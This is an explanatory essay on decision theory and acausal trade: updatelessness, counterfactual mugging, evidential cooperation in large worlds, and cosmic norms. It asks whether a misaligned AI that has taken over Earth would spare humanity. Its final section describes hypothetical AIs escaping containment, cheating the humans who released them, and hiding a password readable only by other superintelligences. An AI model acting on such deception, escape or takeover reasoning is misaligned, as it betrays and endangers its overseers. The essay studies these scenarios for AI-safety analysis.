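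One commenter saw a difference between seeing a coin land and working out a digit of pi. A UDT agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of its possible worlds it is in, but still counts the same worlds as possible. When it works out a digit of pi, it learns that some of those worlds were never possible. The commenter saw no reason to assume that a rule designed for the first situation would work in the second, and leaned towards refusing to pay. The difference is real, but it doesn't answer the argument about the successor, because when the AI writes the program, it can't tell which of its worlds are impossible, and the bet looks good.

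In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the trouble as a change of goals. Before the agent knows the digit, it makes trade-offs between the odd world and the even world, so in effect it cares about both. Once it knows, it cares only about the world that turned out to be consistent. The agent's earlier self therefore has a reason to restrict what its later self can do.

Logical induction does not supply the fixed prior that would prevent this, because its traders keep calculating. Early on, a logical inductor assigns a probability near one half to a very distant binary digit of pi being 1. Once it has had time to calculate, that probability moves close to 0 or 1, and there is no way to recover the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out differently. Benson-Tilsen instead wants a "thin" prior, which takes in no new mathematical facts as the agent thinks for longer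 but still contains enough information to judge the consequences of different policies. It must also let the agent use the results of its calculations when it acts. These requirements are in tension, and the post leaves open whether anything can meet them all.

### How far back to go

An agent can act on an earlier prior only if that prior is specified. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raised this problem within months of Nesov's first post by asking where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. For a coin, the obvious answer is the odds just before the toss, but that answer doesn't work for a digit of pi, which could never have been different.

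*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) shows how much can depend on the choice. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and finds that it is odd, so it creates a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and puts a paperclip maximiser in charge. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, with a staple maximiser in charge. The staple maximiser asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever was put in charge should hand the universe to the other. That deal would have given the paperclip maximiser a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

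Dai asks how far the paperclip maximiser should push its pretended ignorance if the staple maximiser is right. It could also ask what it would have agreed to before it knew the first digit of pi, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. The more it pretends not to know, the more beings have a claim on its universe.

A commenter proposed, as a natural stopping point, that agents who want to coordinate have to set aside only what one of them knows and the other doesn't. Both maximisers can calculate pi, so both can use the answer, and the paperclip maximiser keeps everything. The reply was that if Omega had let the paperclip maximiser rewrite itself before it could do the calculation, it would surely have become an agent that hands over control. The commenter changed position more than once and finally admitted to being confused, and the other person in the exchange was "in a similar state".

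An agent that chooses its policy before learning the facts does not keep bargains over facts already in its prior. Benson-Tilsen has no objection to building some mathematics into the prior, since instability arises only when the agent learns something new. But if the prior of the AI that takes over Earth already contains good evidence that people in our position fail to align their AIs, it would never have agreed to a bargain that depends on their having a decent chance of success. To protect humans, the AI would have to reason from a prior that predates its knowledge of who would win, and training may or may not produce such an AI.

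A very early prior causes a problem because it gives weight to many strange worlds. One of Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Defenders of UDT answered that the player has met Omega and not No-mega. This reply works if her prior already made Omega much more likely than No-mega, but she can't use Omega's appearance as a reason to ignore No-mega. This is the updateless version of Soares's complaint that simulators might reward an AI for anything at all.

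Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that the problem is general. Suppose an agent's prior gave a 50% chance that it would find itself in Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. Even knowing it is on Earth, an agent following UDT would still refuse Omega, because the rewards it might have received from the lizards outweigh those it might have received on heads. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world it did not expect, and a broad prior is bound to contain something like Lizard World. So the usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

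Demski also has Omega return every week, forever, over the same coin flip. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for another $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which the player would have paid. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 because it would have received $1 million had the coin landed heads. Demski expects that many readers who were happy to pay once will feel foolish by then, and more so if a digit of pi replaces the coin.

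One remedy he considers is "Eventual Learning". The agent still chooses policies from a prior, but the prior includes everything the agent knew up to some point in the past, and that point moves steadily forward. The agent can honour a lost bet for a while, but it stops paying once its prior includes the result of the coin toss. Keeping humans alive for a billion years looks more like paying Omega at each weekly visit than like making a single payment. An AI that learned in this way might spare them at first, then stop some time after proving that the bargain had gone against it. If most of the sacrifice came at the start, it might have little reason to stop, but its decision theory would no longer require it to keep the bargain.

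Demski imagines a critic objecting that an agent that foresees this change will want to prevent it by rewriting itself. He replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would avoid rewriting themselves either, and that an agent with a broad enough prior might do so out of ignorance. He adds that people do not know exactly what their own prior is. If they built an AI and gave it their best guess, they would want it to correct the guess as it learned more, which means letting it update on something. He also suggests that the possible worlds could bargain over how much weight each gets. The tails world might then agree to give up $100 once or twice for the heads world, but not every week forever.

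*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since made some progress. It sketches basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when an agent would keep its own design over time. LessWrong's summary of *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes people as seeking the compromise, an agent whose probabilities change somewhat but do not fully follow the evidence.

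### What the other world would be

Even with the right prior, predicting what the agent would have done in the world that did not happen can be a problem. In the original mugging, Omega can easily do this by imagining that the coin landed the other way and running its prediction. But if the outcome depends on the millionth digit of pi instead, and that digit is odd, then a world in which it is even contains a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the agent would have paid and that it would have refused.

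People do answer questions of this sort sensibly. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine asking a mathematician what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The mathematician would probably reply that some elliptic curves (a type of equation in two variables) would lack a property called modularity, and would not say that 2 + 2 would be 5. Garrabrant and colleagues thought it unclear how well logical inductors handle such questions. The rule that people follow is hard to state. A commenter on Nesov's second post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The obvious answer is 38, but someone multiplying in binary would never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9 in that form and might get a different result.

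Nesov proposed that Omega find the routine in the player's program that works out whether the digit is odd, replace it with the opposite answer, and run the edited program. The result is a different program, but it contains no contradiction. A critic asked whether Omega could do the same for a world in which 0 is odd or 1 is even. Nesov replied that such facts appear throughout a mind, so the edit would be much harder, but not different in principle. The critic concluded that there is "no objective answer" to what an agent would do if 1 were even, because the answer depends on how Omega makes the edit. An agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself so that the edit gave whatever result earned the reward.

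Omega can instead ask what the agent would do if somebody *told* it that the digit was even. This question has an objective answer, because Omega can run the agent's program with that message as its input. This works well for an agent that believes the message. An agent that checks the calculation will notice that the message is false, and Omega can then learn little from its behaviour about what it would do if the message were true.

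The same discussion raised a way round the difficulty, based on Dai's own theory. If Omega predicts by running an edited copy of the agent, then an agent whose routine returns "even" might be that copy, so it cannot be sure that the digit is even. It should therefore act as though it did not know the digit, and pay. This argument turns uncertainty about mathematics into self-locating uncertainty, much as the Karma Tests do. It shares their weakness, since it holds only as long as the agent thinks it likely that somebody is running edited versions of its mind.

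In the discussion of the 2012 post, another commenter suggested comparing proof lengths. If the shortest proof that "the digit is even" implies "the agent pays" is much shorter than the shortest proof that it implies "the agent refuses", Omega should conclude that the agent would pay. The post's defender liked this idea. The objection was that some digits might have very short proofs. A short proof that the digit is odd would give an equally short proof that its being even implies anything, so the agent could lose the reward through no fault of its own. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes another attempt, which gives each mathematical theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. Impossible worlds then get a graded score instead of zero. Like the others, this attempt failed when Omega had to evaluate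 what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

In a bargain over humanity, the partner faces this problem on a far larger scale. The partner might be a friendly AI in a world where alignment turned out to be easy. Before it makes any paperclips as its side of the bargain, it has to work out what a paperclip maximiser would have done with Earth if alignment had been hard. If the difficulty of alignment is a fact of logic, that paperclip maximiser lives in an impossible world. The partner could
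 set aside a digit of pi by removing the one routine that computes it, but the difficulty of alignment is connected to everything that both AIs know about learning, planning and computation. Two partners who removed different parts of that knowledge could reach different conclusions about the same paperclip maximiser, and it would then be unclear what the maximiser had to do to get its paperclips.

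*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) includes this among seven open problems. It is unclear how to define "if my program output this" for facts of logic, or whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions. It is also unclear how to make an agent updateless about logic at all. UDT also assumes that an agent can access its own source code and use it to study how its choices match those of others. People lack this access, and how they should reason about such matches is an open question.

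Another of the problems counts against the idea that clever agents will naturally converge on UDT. Suppose that 99% of a population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet in pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the twins case. If the UDT agents cooperate, they win $990,000 on average and the CDT agents win $991,000, so a CDT agent would not want to become more like the UDT agents.

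One researcher replied to Dai that a newer theory of learning agents had made progress on several of the seven problems. Dai was still comfortable with the claim that "most are wide open".

### Caring only about the real world

A more basic objection is that the agent should not care about the other world at all. Dai debated this with another commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The commenter cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act as if unreal worlds mattered. The commenter takes the usual argument for doing so to be that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time, but finds no independent support for that requirement. On this view, a player who knows the coin landed tails should keep her $100, and an AI that has proved humans were always going to lose should use the Earth for something else.

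Dai replied that this doesn't explain why your earlier self would ever want to overrule your later self. If you care only about the real world and are sure there is just one, your later self knows more about which world that is, so it is in a strictly better position to choose. Wanting to overrule it suggests that something has gone wrong. It would make more sense if many worlds existed and your values kept narrowing to the ones you might still be in, because your two selves would then want different things. But Dai found it odd for an altruist to have values like that, since the people in the other worlds would matter no less than before.

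The commenter answered with a well-known puzzle. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift to town only if they are going to pay on reaching a cash machine there. In the desert, the traveller is better off if the driver predicts payment, but once at the cash machine, they are better off keeping the money. The traveller's earlier and later selves have different incentives because they are in different situations, and the commenter did not think it helpful to say that their values differ.

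Dai's argument shows that an agent that updates will sometimes disagree with its own earlier plans, and will give something up to bind itself in advance if it can, but this doesn't make the later self mistaken. By the time an AI controls the Earth and has done the calculation, the later self decides. Unless the earlier self has already bound it, the humans can rely only on the later self's opinion of UDT.

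The objection also has limits. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. A player who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead in the real world, and one who never pays gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the real world could therefore pay, as long as she takes her choice as a guide to what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. Trade with partners in distant galaxies or other branches can work the same way, because the payment exists somewhere. The objection applies when the only partner who would have paid lives in a logically impossible world.

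In the same exchange, Dai, who had first set out UDT in 2009, wrote, "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT." Dai still thought it better than any other specific approach, but it had too many open problems, and somebody might well find a replacement. Dai was more strongly opposed to building UDT into AIs. If reasoning by UDT favors keeping UDT, as its supporters hope, an AI that started with it would never choose to give it up.

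## Cooperation with distant civilisations, from 2017

Nelson's tests and Nesov's puzzle both need somebody to simulate or predict what the other side does. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld described a way for distant civilisations to cooperate that needs neither. An agent promotes the values of others it can never meet, because its own choice is evidence that agents who think like it are choosing the same way. Oesterheld called this "multiverse-wide superrationality", and most writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A misaligned AI that reasoned this way might keep humans alive because sparing them would lead it to expect more agents elsewhere to serve its goals.

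### The argument and its premises

Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Each of twenty players sends in either a C, which gives every other player $2, or a D, which gives the sender $5. If they all send D they get $5 each, and if they all send C they get $38 each. Players who think alike have a reason to send C, as in the game against a twin. This seldom matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice. Oesterheld argues that it matters a great deal if four things are true:

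1. The universe contains a great many agents that we can never observe or reach. Space may be infinite, for example, or the many-worlds interpretation may be correct.
2. Some of those agents think about dilemmas like this one much as we do, so their choices correlate with ours.
3. Agents want different things, and some of them care about what happens outside their own region.
4. Agents can sometimes advance somebody else's goals at little cost to their own.

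Oesterheld illustrates the fourth premise with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. More work on suffering would be worth 1 by her own values. The same effort spent on happy societies, art and science could be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who want those things. One of those agents may live in a world that already has many interesting things but also a lot of suffering, which that agent could relieve with little effort. Both do better if each helps the other's cause.

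The correlations in the second premise don't have to be strong. Suppose 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, but a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld distinguishes this from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because with so many nearly independent agents, some extra cooperation is almost certain.

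Our cooperation could make some others less likely to cooperate, but a large group can't consist mainly of opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Oesterheld shows that the average covariance among *n* agents, a measure of how far two choices move together, can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large.

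The third premise excludes an AI that wants only paperclips it has made itself.

Suppose that *n* perfectly correlated agents can each create either a benefit *b*ᵤ for themselves or a benefit *b* for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help, each of the *n* helpers has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, so each agent expects to receive *kb*. Helping is better whenever *kb* > *b*ᵤ. In this idealised case, agents give their own goals no priority over anyone else's, and they all serve a mixture of the cooperators' values.

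*Invitation to comment on a draft*, a short note about the 2017 paper, explains that agent X may help agent Y even if X is certain that Y can do nothing in return, because helping makes it more likely that agents in a similar position will help X. X doesn't need to check whether they did, just as a player facing her own copy doesn't need to see the copy's move. So humans at the mercy of an AI would not have to offer it anything in return for being spared.

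But Oesterheld also argues that an agent benefits from helping others only if they are superrational cooperators too. Most humans have never considered cooperating with distant civilisations, so an AI would have little reason of this kind to help them for their own sake. Its reason would be that cooperators elsewhere want a species like ours to survive.

### Paperclips for a species

Suppose a paperclip-making AI controls a planet with a species like ours on it. A civilisation of guardians in another region wants such species to survive. If the AI spares the species, it makes one fewer unit of paperclips. The guardians value the species' survival as much as 20 units of their own resources. They can turn each unit of resources into one unit of paperclips, and they are considering making five.

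| | Cost to the one who acts | Worth to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **AI spares the species** | 1 | 20 |
| **Guardians make paperclips** | 5 | 5 |

If the two choices always match, cooperating gains the AI 4 units and the guardians 15. If cooperating makes each think the other is only 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the AI gains 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 unit and the guardians gain 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 3. At 10 percentage points, the AI would lose half a unit. The guardians could make cooperation worthwhile for the AI by offering it more than 10 units, but they would lose heavily because they could expect only 0.1 × 20 = 2 units in return.

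*Asymmetric ECL*, part of a 2023 series of posts by Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a general test for such cases. A side's influence is how much its cooperation raises the probability that the other side cooperates. Its leverage is how much the other side gains for each unit the first side gives up. If one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists when the product of both influences and both leverages is greater than 1. The AI's leverage is 20 and the guardians' is 1. In the case that works, each side's influence is 0.4, so the product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 × 1 = 3.2. In the case that doesn't, each side's influence is 0.1, so the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 0.2.

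The test changes in a large universe, where there are many AIs like this one and many guardians. What the AI does on its own planet hardly affects the total. The main drawback of cooperating is that it makes other paperclip AIs more likely to spare *their* planets' species. Finnveden therefore divides the product by both sides' influences on their own kind. In his example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have influences of 0.1 on each other and a combined leverage of 6. A single pair can't make a deal, because the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.06. But in a large universe where each also has an influence of only 0.2 on its own kind, the result is 0.06 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2), or 1.5, so they can make a deal. With the same influences, the result for the AI and the guardians would be 5.

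So weak correlations can be enough, provided that an agent's correlation with its own kind is weak too. With a combined leverage of 20, each side's influence on the other must be more than about 22% of its influence on its own kind. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values, and that this is probably true of advanced superintelligences too. If the ratio were 1% on both sides, the leverage would have to exceed 10,000. That is possible if sparing a planet takes almost none of an AI's resources, but the result depends heavily on a ratio nobody has measured.

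### Not knowing who is out there

An AI would also be unsure what kinds of agent exist and how common they are. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models this uncertainty formally. Each player has a type, which covers its values and circumstances. Treutlein assumes that value adds up across regions, which holds for someone who wants to maximise total happiness but not for someone who wants to maximise average happiness. Treutlein also assumes that players of the same type hold the same beliefs and act alike.

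With two types, the main result is simple. Let *q* be the probability an agent gives to any other player being of the other type. If the other type's cooperation is worth *G* to it and its own type's cooperation costs it *L*, it gains from the deal when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

If an AI is certain that everyone else is like it, then *q* = 0 and it has nobody to trade with. The value of *q* can also reflect doubts about whether others reason similarly enough.

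The deal can still work when guardians are rare, if both sides agree on how rare they are. Suppose both think a tenth of agents are guardians and the rest are paperclip AIs. The AI gains if the guardians give more than 9 units each, and the guardians gain if they give less than 180 each, because there are nine species for each guardian to save. Finnveden also finds that the numbers on each side cancel out. But the guardians may not have enough resources to make the trade. If they were one in a million, each would have to compensate AIs for almost a million planets.

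Disagreement about how common each type of agent is does more damage. If each side thinks that only a tenth of agents are of the other type, the AI wants more than 9 units and the guardians will offer no more than about 2.2. Both beliefs might be reasonable, because each side can treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common.

Treutlein examines how fast the gains shrink as *q* falls from one half to zero. If the value of resources grows with their square root, halving *q* cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. Treutlein notes that Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease" in 2017, because each agent expects less help and so also gives less. The gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because each agent's last units of resources are then worth very little to it.

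The agents must also settle on the same bargain without talking. In the species example, with both kinds equally common, every payment between 1 and 20 units leaves both better off. Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than not cooperating can be an equilibrium, so equilibrium does not help them choose. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would set the payment at 10.5 units. Treutlein thinks agents might converge on it because a few plausible principles lead to it. But a guardian who expected 5 and an AI that expected 10.5 would have no way to find out that they disagreed.

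Some groups might also do better by leaving others out. In an example of Finnveden's, each of two players can press a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player. If both press, they each gain $2 and the third player loses $2. The first two couldn't make up the third player's loss without giving up some of their gain. Two kinds of AI might be in this position if each wanted the other to use up inhabited planets, with the guardians as the third player.

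### Partners who may not exist

Treutlein's players know which types are possible, but a real AI would have to work that out, and the obstacles are mostly practical. Civilisations may be so unlike one another that nobody can guess who else exists. Their goals may clash, or they may have incompatible ideas of a fair split. Some designers may deliberately build AIs that refuse to trade acausally. Each of these obstacles shrinks the network, and those who remain give less because of the double decrease. Still, there may be so many possible partners that a lot of trade happens anyway.

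A bolder proposal includes agents who do not exist. Before anyone knew which agents would come into being, all possible agents might have agreed to maximise a single mixture of their goals. An existing agent that honours this deal gets nothing back from those that don't exist. The parties would also need to share a prior, and it is unclear how much effort each would have to put into excluding logically impossible agents. An AI following evidential decision theory (EDT) would ignore partners it knew did not exist. An updateless AI might honour the deal for the same reason it would pay Omega.

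The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published Oesterheld's paper, has since written in its *Overview* of this work that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities".

### What an AI could learn

An AI that had taken over Earth would soon learn that it was far stronger than the humans there. This would end a bargain that relied on the humans returning the favour, but it would not undermine ECL, because the benefit the AI expects under ECL comes from other regions, where its strength on Earth makes no difference. It may have to reconsider which agents resemble it, since an agent's circumstances are part of its type. If the AI knows it rules a planet, its own choice is the strongest evidence about what other agents that rule planets will do. Some of those agents would be guardians, so winning would not by itself remove the AI's reason to cooperate.

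Learning what other agents value would change whom the AI helps. It would have more reason to spare humans if it found that guardians were more common than it had thought. If it found that no cooperator cared about species like ours, it would still have a reason to cooperate, but it could do so by making something else they value, such as staples. Oesterheld expects smarter descendants to be better at working out how to benefit distant cooperators. That would help humanity only if those cooperators want humans to survive.

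If an AI follows EDT, learning how others choose can remove this reason entirely, as the postal worker's forecast did for the player who received it. The AI can't observe agents beyond its reach, but it might work out what kinds of mind arise and how they reason. Oesterheld describes the correlation between similar agents as logical, and gives an example of how it could end. Omega predicts your behaviour and tells you that the 100th digit of pi is 7 if you raise your arm and 1 if you don't. In a sense, you can then choose the digit, but only while you don't know it.

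A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections, noticed that learning a lot about a partner seems to help ordinary acausal trade but harm ECL, and suspected that this was because the two involve learning different things. That seems right, because knowing a partner's goals and methods makes a bargain easier to design, while knowing its decision leaves an EDT agent with nothing to influence.

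Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* argues that such an AI would often look for some of this information. Seeing what others have chosen predictably destroys an agent's influence over those choices, but other evidence can raise or lower its estimate of that influence without lowering the estimate on average. An EDT agent will gather such evidence if doing so takes few enough resources and might change its mind about a deal.

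Finnveden's main example has three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Carol's and Carol's influences Alice's, in each case by 50 percentage points. If Alice helps Bob, whom she influences, Bob becomes more likely to help Carol, whom he influences, and Alice gains nothing. She should instead help Carol, who influences her, because this makes Bob more likely to help Alice, who influences him. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents.

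Now suppose that each influence is either total or absent, with equal probability, and that Alice can pay 10 cents to learn whether Carol's influence over her is total. If she helps Carol only when it is, and Bob follows the matching rule, she pays out half as often and her gain rises to 90 cents. Carol gets nothing in the other half of cases. An AI that reasoned this way would want to know which guardians thought their choices had any influence over AIs like itself. If it found that none thought so, it would have no reason of this kind to help them.

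An AI might also rewrite itself before it learns too much. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents that the original was correlated with when it made the change, and would not care about the successor's own correlations. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which paying $1 sends the other player $10. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy a program that would make the same choice as a cooperative program of hers. Her cooperative program would pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But if Alice's choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, she will still deploy one that never pays. A rewritten AI would therefore keep its reason to spare humans only if the earlier version was already correlated with the right agents.

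*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the general survey in Finnveden's series, notes that nobody yet has a formal decision theory under which learning more can't leave an agent worse off. An updateless AI would come closest to avoiding that harm, if it had a suitable prior.

### Do distant agents want humans?

This all assumes that guardians exist, and ECL gives no reason to think they do. Soares's question about why distant agents would trade for human survival rather than giant gold obelisks applies here too. Agents might have many values that seem friendly to us and still not require an AI to leave us alive.

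Concern about suffering is probably one of the more common values among distant civilisations. Finnveden discusses the view that a good future requires getting many complicated, specifically human things right, while suffering is bad wherever it occurs. If that is correct, many more aliens may share our dislike of suffering than our idea of a good life. If ten times as many do, but they correlate with us half as strongly, preventing suffering would become five times as valuable relative to everything else. An AI that reached the same conclusion would avoid torturing humans but could still kill them painlessly.

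Agents who value happy minds might prefer the AI to use Earth's matter for minds that are happier and need fewer resources to run. Those who value variety might settle for a detailed record of human biology and culture, or a small simulated population. Agents who care only about their own species and its relatives gain nothing from humanity's survival.

The most promising partners are civilisations that want any intelligent species to keep its home. They might have evolved, built an AI and only just kept control of it, so they could easily imagine being in our position. This seems plausible to me, and a preference for leaving other species alive is simpler than a preference for human art or human families. But it is a guess, because nobody has observed such civilisations. Sympathy may also not be enough, since people on Earth sympathise with other species and still drive many of them to extinction.

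The AI's choices must also correlate with those of these civilisations. Finnveden thinks that human choices are weaker evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because an AI's mind and the decisions it faces are probably less like ours. Evolved guardians would differ from a misaligned AI in the same way. The AI may have more in common with other misaligned AIs, and they could trade paperclips for staples without caring about humans. An aligned AI acting for an evolved species might be a better match for the misaligned AI than the species itself, since it could have a similar mind and a similar amount of power.

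Finnveden guesses that one person's decision is at least 10% as much evidence about people who disagree with them on values as about people who agree. If the same figure held in both directions between AIs and guardians, their combined leverage would have to exceed 100. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that the reasons given for changing priorities because of ECL are all inconclusive, and that people should start by assuming it makes no difference.

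### Norms in place of bargains

A general rule might still protect humans even if few distant agents care about us in particular. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch (2023) argues that people who think about acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties. He argues that a civilisation would do better to ask what distant civilisations as a whole value or tolerate, since many of them might then reward it simultaneously. Each civilisation also has some influence over the rules, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

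Critch expects norms about boundaries to be common. A boundary can be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, and respecting it means crossing only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch extends this to aliens, who should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. A norm like this could protect humans even if no one were fond of them, because an AI that took Earth apart for materials would break it.

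Agents could arrive at such norms by writing arguments about each other, without having to simulate one another. Critch points to a result in logic called Payor's Lemma to explain why this need not lead to an endless regress of agents imagining each other's reasoning. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps some norm. Suppose the agents can prove that *x* holds whenever there is a proof of "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The lemma then gives a proof of *x* in six lines. So if agents keep a norm once they have checked that checking it leads to its being kept, they will all keep it.

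Critch did not claim that this would save humanity. *Acausal normalcy* warns that such norms are probably "not so compelling that AI technologies would automatically discover and obey them". After all, humans often break norms they know about.

A reviewer of the post agreed that thinking about the acausal economy as a whole was useful, but doubted that its norms would make a paperclip maximiser kind to humans. People's usual reason to be nice is that they want others to be nice to them, which is less persuasive to an agent with little to fear from others. The norms might apply only to civilisations more advanced than ours, or our treatment of animals might already count as defection, in which case others could treat us the same way. The reviewer added that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we can't guess. Searching for proofs is often impractical, and nobody knows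 how to extend these results much beyond simple games.

By early 2026 Critch had developed the idea into "Schelling goodness". A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to pick it. Something is good in this sense if the members of some population would call it good when all trying to give the same answer. The population can be a family, a country or every civilisation in the cosmos. Critch suspects that an AI would be easier to align with norms that the whole cosmos could converge on than with arbitrary ones, and thinks that paying some attention to these shared norms would make destructive conflict between humans and AI less likely.

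One critic asked why anybody should act on these norms. The critic argued that civilisations might converge on following their own moral sense, and that we don't need to coordinate with civilisations we will never meet. Critch replied that the norms are one consideration among others and need not override the rest. That is a reasonable answer for people who already want to weigh everything that might matter morally. A paperclip maximiser would comply only if it expected more paperclips as a result, which brings back the questions of who would reward it and whether they care about us.

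### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes a "cosmic host" that might do the rewarding. The host is whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because several quite different views of the world each imply one.

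Even if the host cannot reach our region, it can influence an AI here through acausal trade, if the AI cares about what happens in the places the host controls. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the host's norms, and willing to follow them as far as this serves its interests. If the only reasons to follow them are moral, it will do so only if it has moral motives.

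The norms might not favour humans. Bostrom warns that the host may find it objectionable to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth. The host might well prefer AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy, because they make better partners. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, but a resource-hungry AI might not. If takeovers tend to produce resource-hungry AIs with competing goals, the host has a reason to want humans to solve alignment. If takeovers nearly always produce AIs with the *same* goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, the host may prefer another takeover.

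*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a reply to Bostrom, finds that the idea relies on assumptions about what motivates advanced AIs, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds end up thinking alike. It argues that all of these assumptions need better support.

Bostrom also suggests that some of the self-interested reasons for following the host's norms may depend on "particular kinds of uncertainty" that a better-informed civilisation will no longer have. He compares this to choosing rules from behind a veil of ignorance, where even selfish people have a reason to be fair because they don't yet know what position they will occupy. Bostrom is writing about humanity's future, but the point applies at least as much to an AI that has taken over the Earth. It may have had good reason to favour a norm protecting weak species while it didn't yet know whether it would need protection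 itself.

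## What sparing humanity would cost and who could pay, 2022 to 2024

Distant agents who want humans to survive would still have to give the AI something it wants in return. Soares argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that they probably wouldn't. Matolcsi replied in September 2024 with an offer of ten planets, and commenters tried to work out how much an AI would lose by leaving humans alive.

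### Bargaining with an AI nobody can read

An AI gains nothing by keeping a bargain with people who would have acted the same way even if the AI were going to cheat them. In this respect, they are like Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it.

Soares imagines that some people have a paperclip-making AI locked in a computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. He expects that it would hack or talk its way out, but sets this aside. The people study its code, decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and release it, because a quarter of the universe on average is more than they expect from the next laboratory's AI. An AI that meant to cheat them would have passed the same inspection and ended up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one. To make honesty worthwhile for the AI, they would have to understand it well enough to release only the honest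 kind. Soares thinks that anyone who could do that could probably build an AI that was good to them without a bargain.

The AI might also worry that cheating humans would deter better trading partners. Soares suggests that it could hide a password in a part of its mind that only another superintelligence could read, and cooperate with those who find it. It could then keep its bargains with aliens and still cheat humans.

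Asking an AI for less helps surprisingly little. Soares puts one star system at roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so an AI should hand one over if it sees even a 10⁻²⁴ chance that its release depended on doing so. To refuse, it would have to put that chance lower still, and 10⁻²⁴ is already about the chance of correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row. Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that sure after studying how the humans made their decision and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place.

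This is a strong argument against bargains between an AI and the people who built it. It is a weaker argument against bargains with a distant civilisation that has its own superintelligence, which might be able to predict the AI very well. The harder question there is whether the civilisation would want to spend resources on such a bargain.

### Why friendly aliens might spend it elsewhere

Soares expects friendly civilisations to buy happy lives wherever a given amount of resources buys the most. The same resources would support more people in a universe run by a friendly AI than in one ruled by a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser wants every planet for paperclips and would have to be compensated for each one. Friendly civilisations would also have many other uses for their resources, and might care about Earth only a little.

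One reader asked about humans in other quantum branches who had succeeded in aligning their AI. Soares replied that they would have no reason to fill half their universe with paperclips in exchange for half a universe of happy people, since they could fill their own half with happy people instead. He also guessed that one big universe is worth more than two small ones, because people can have more fun together.

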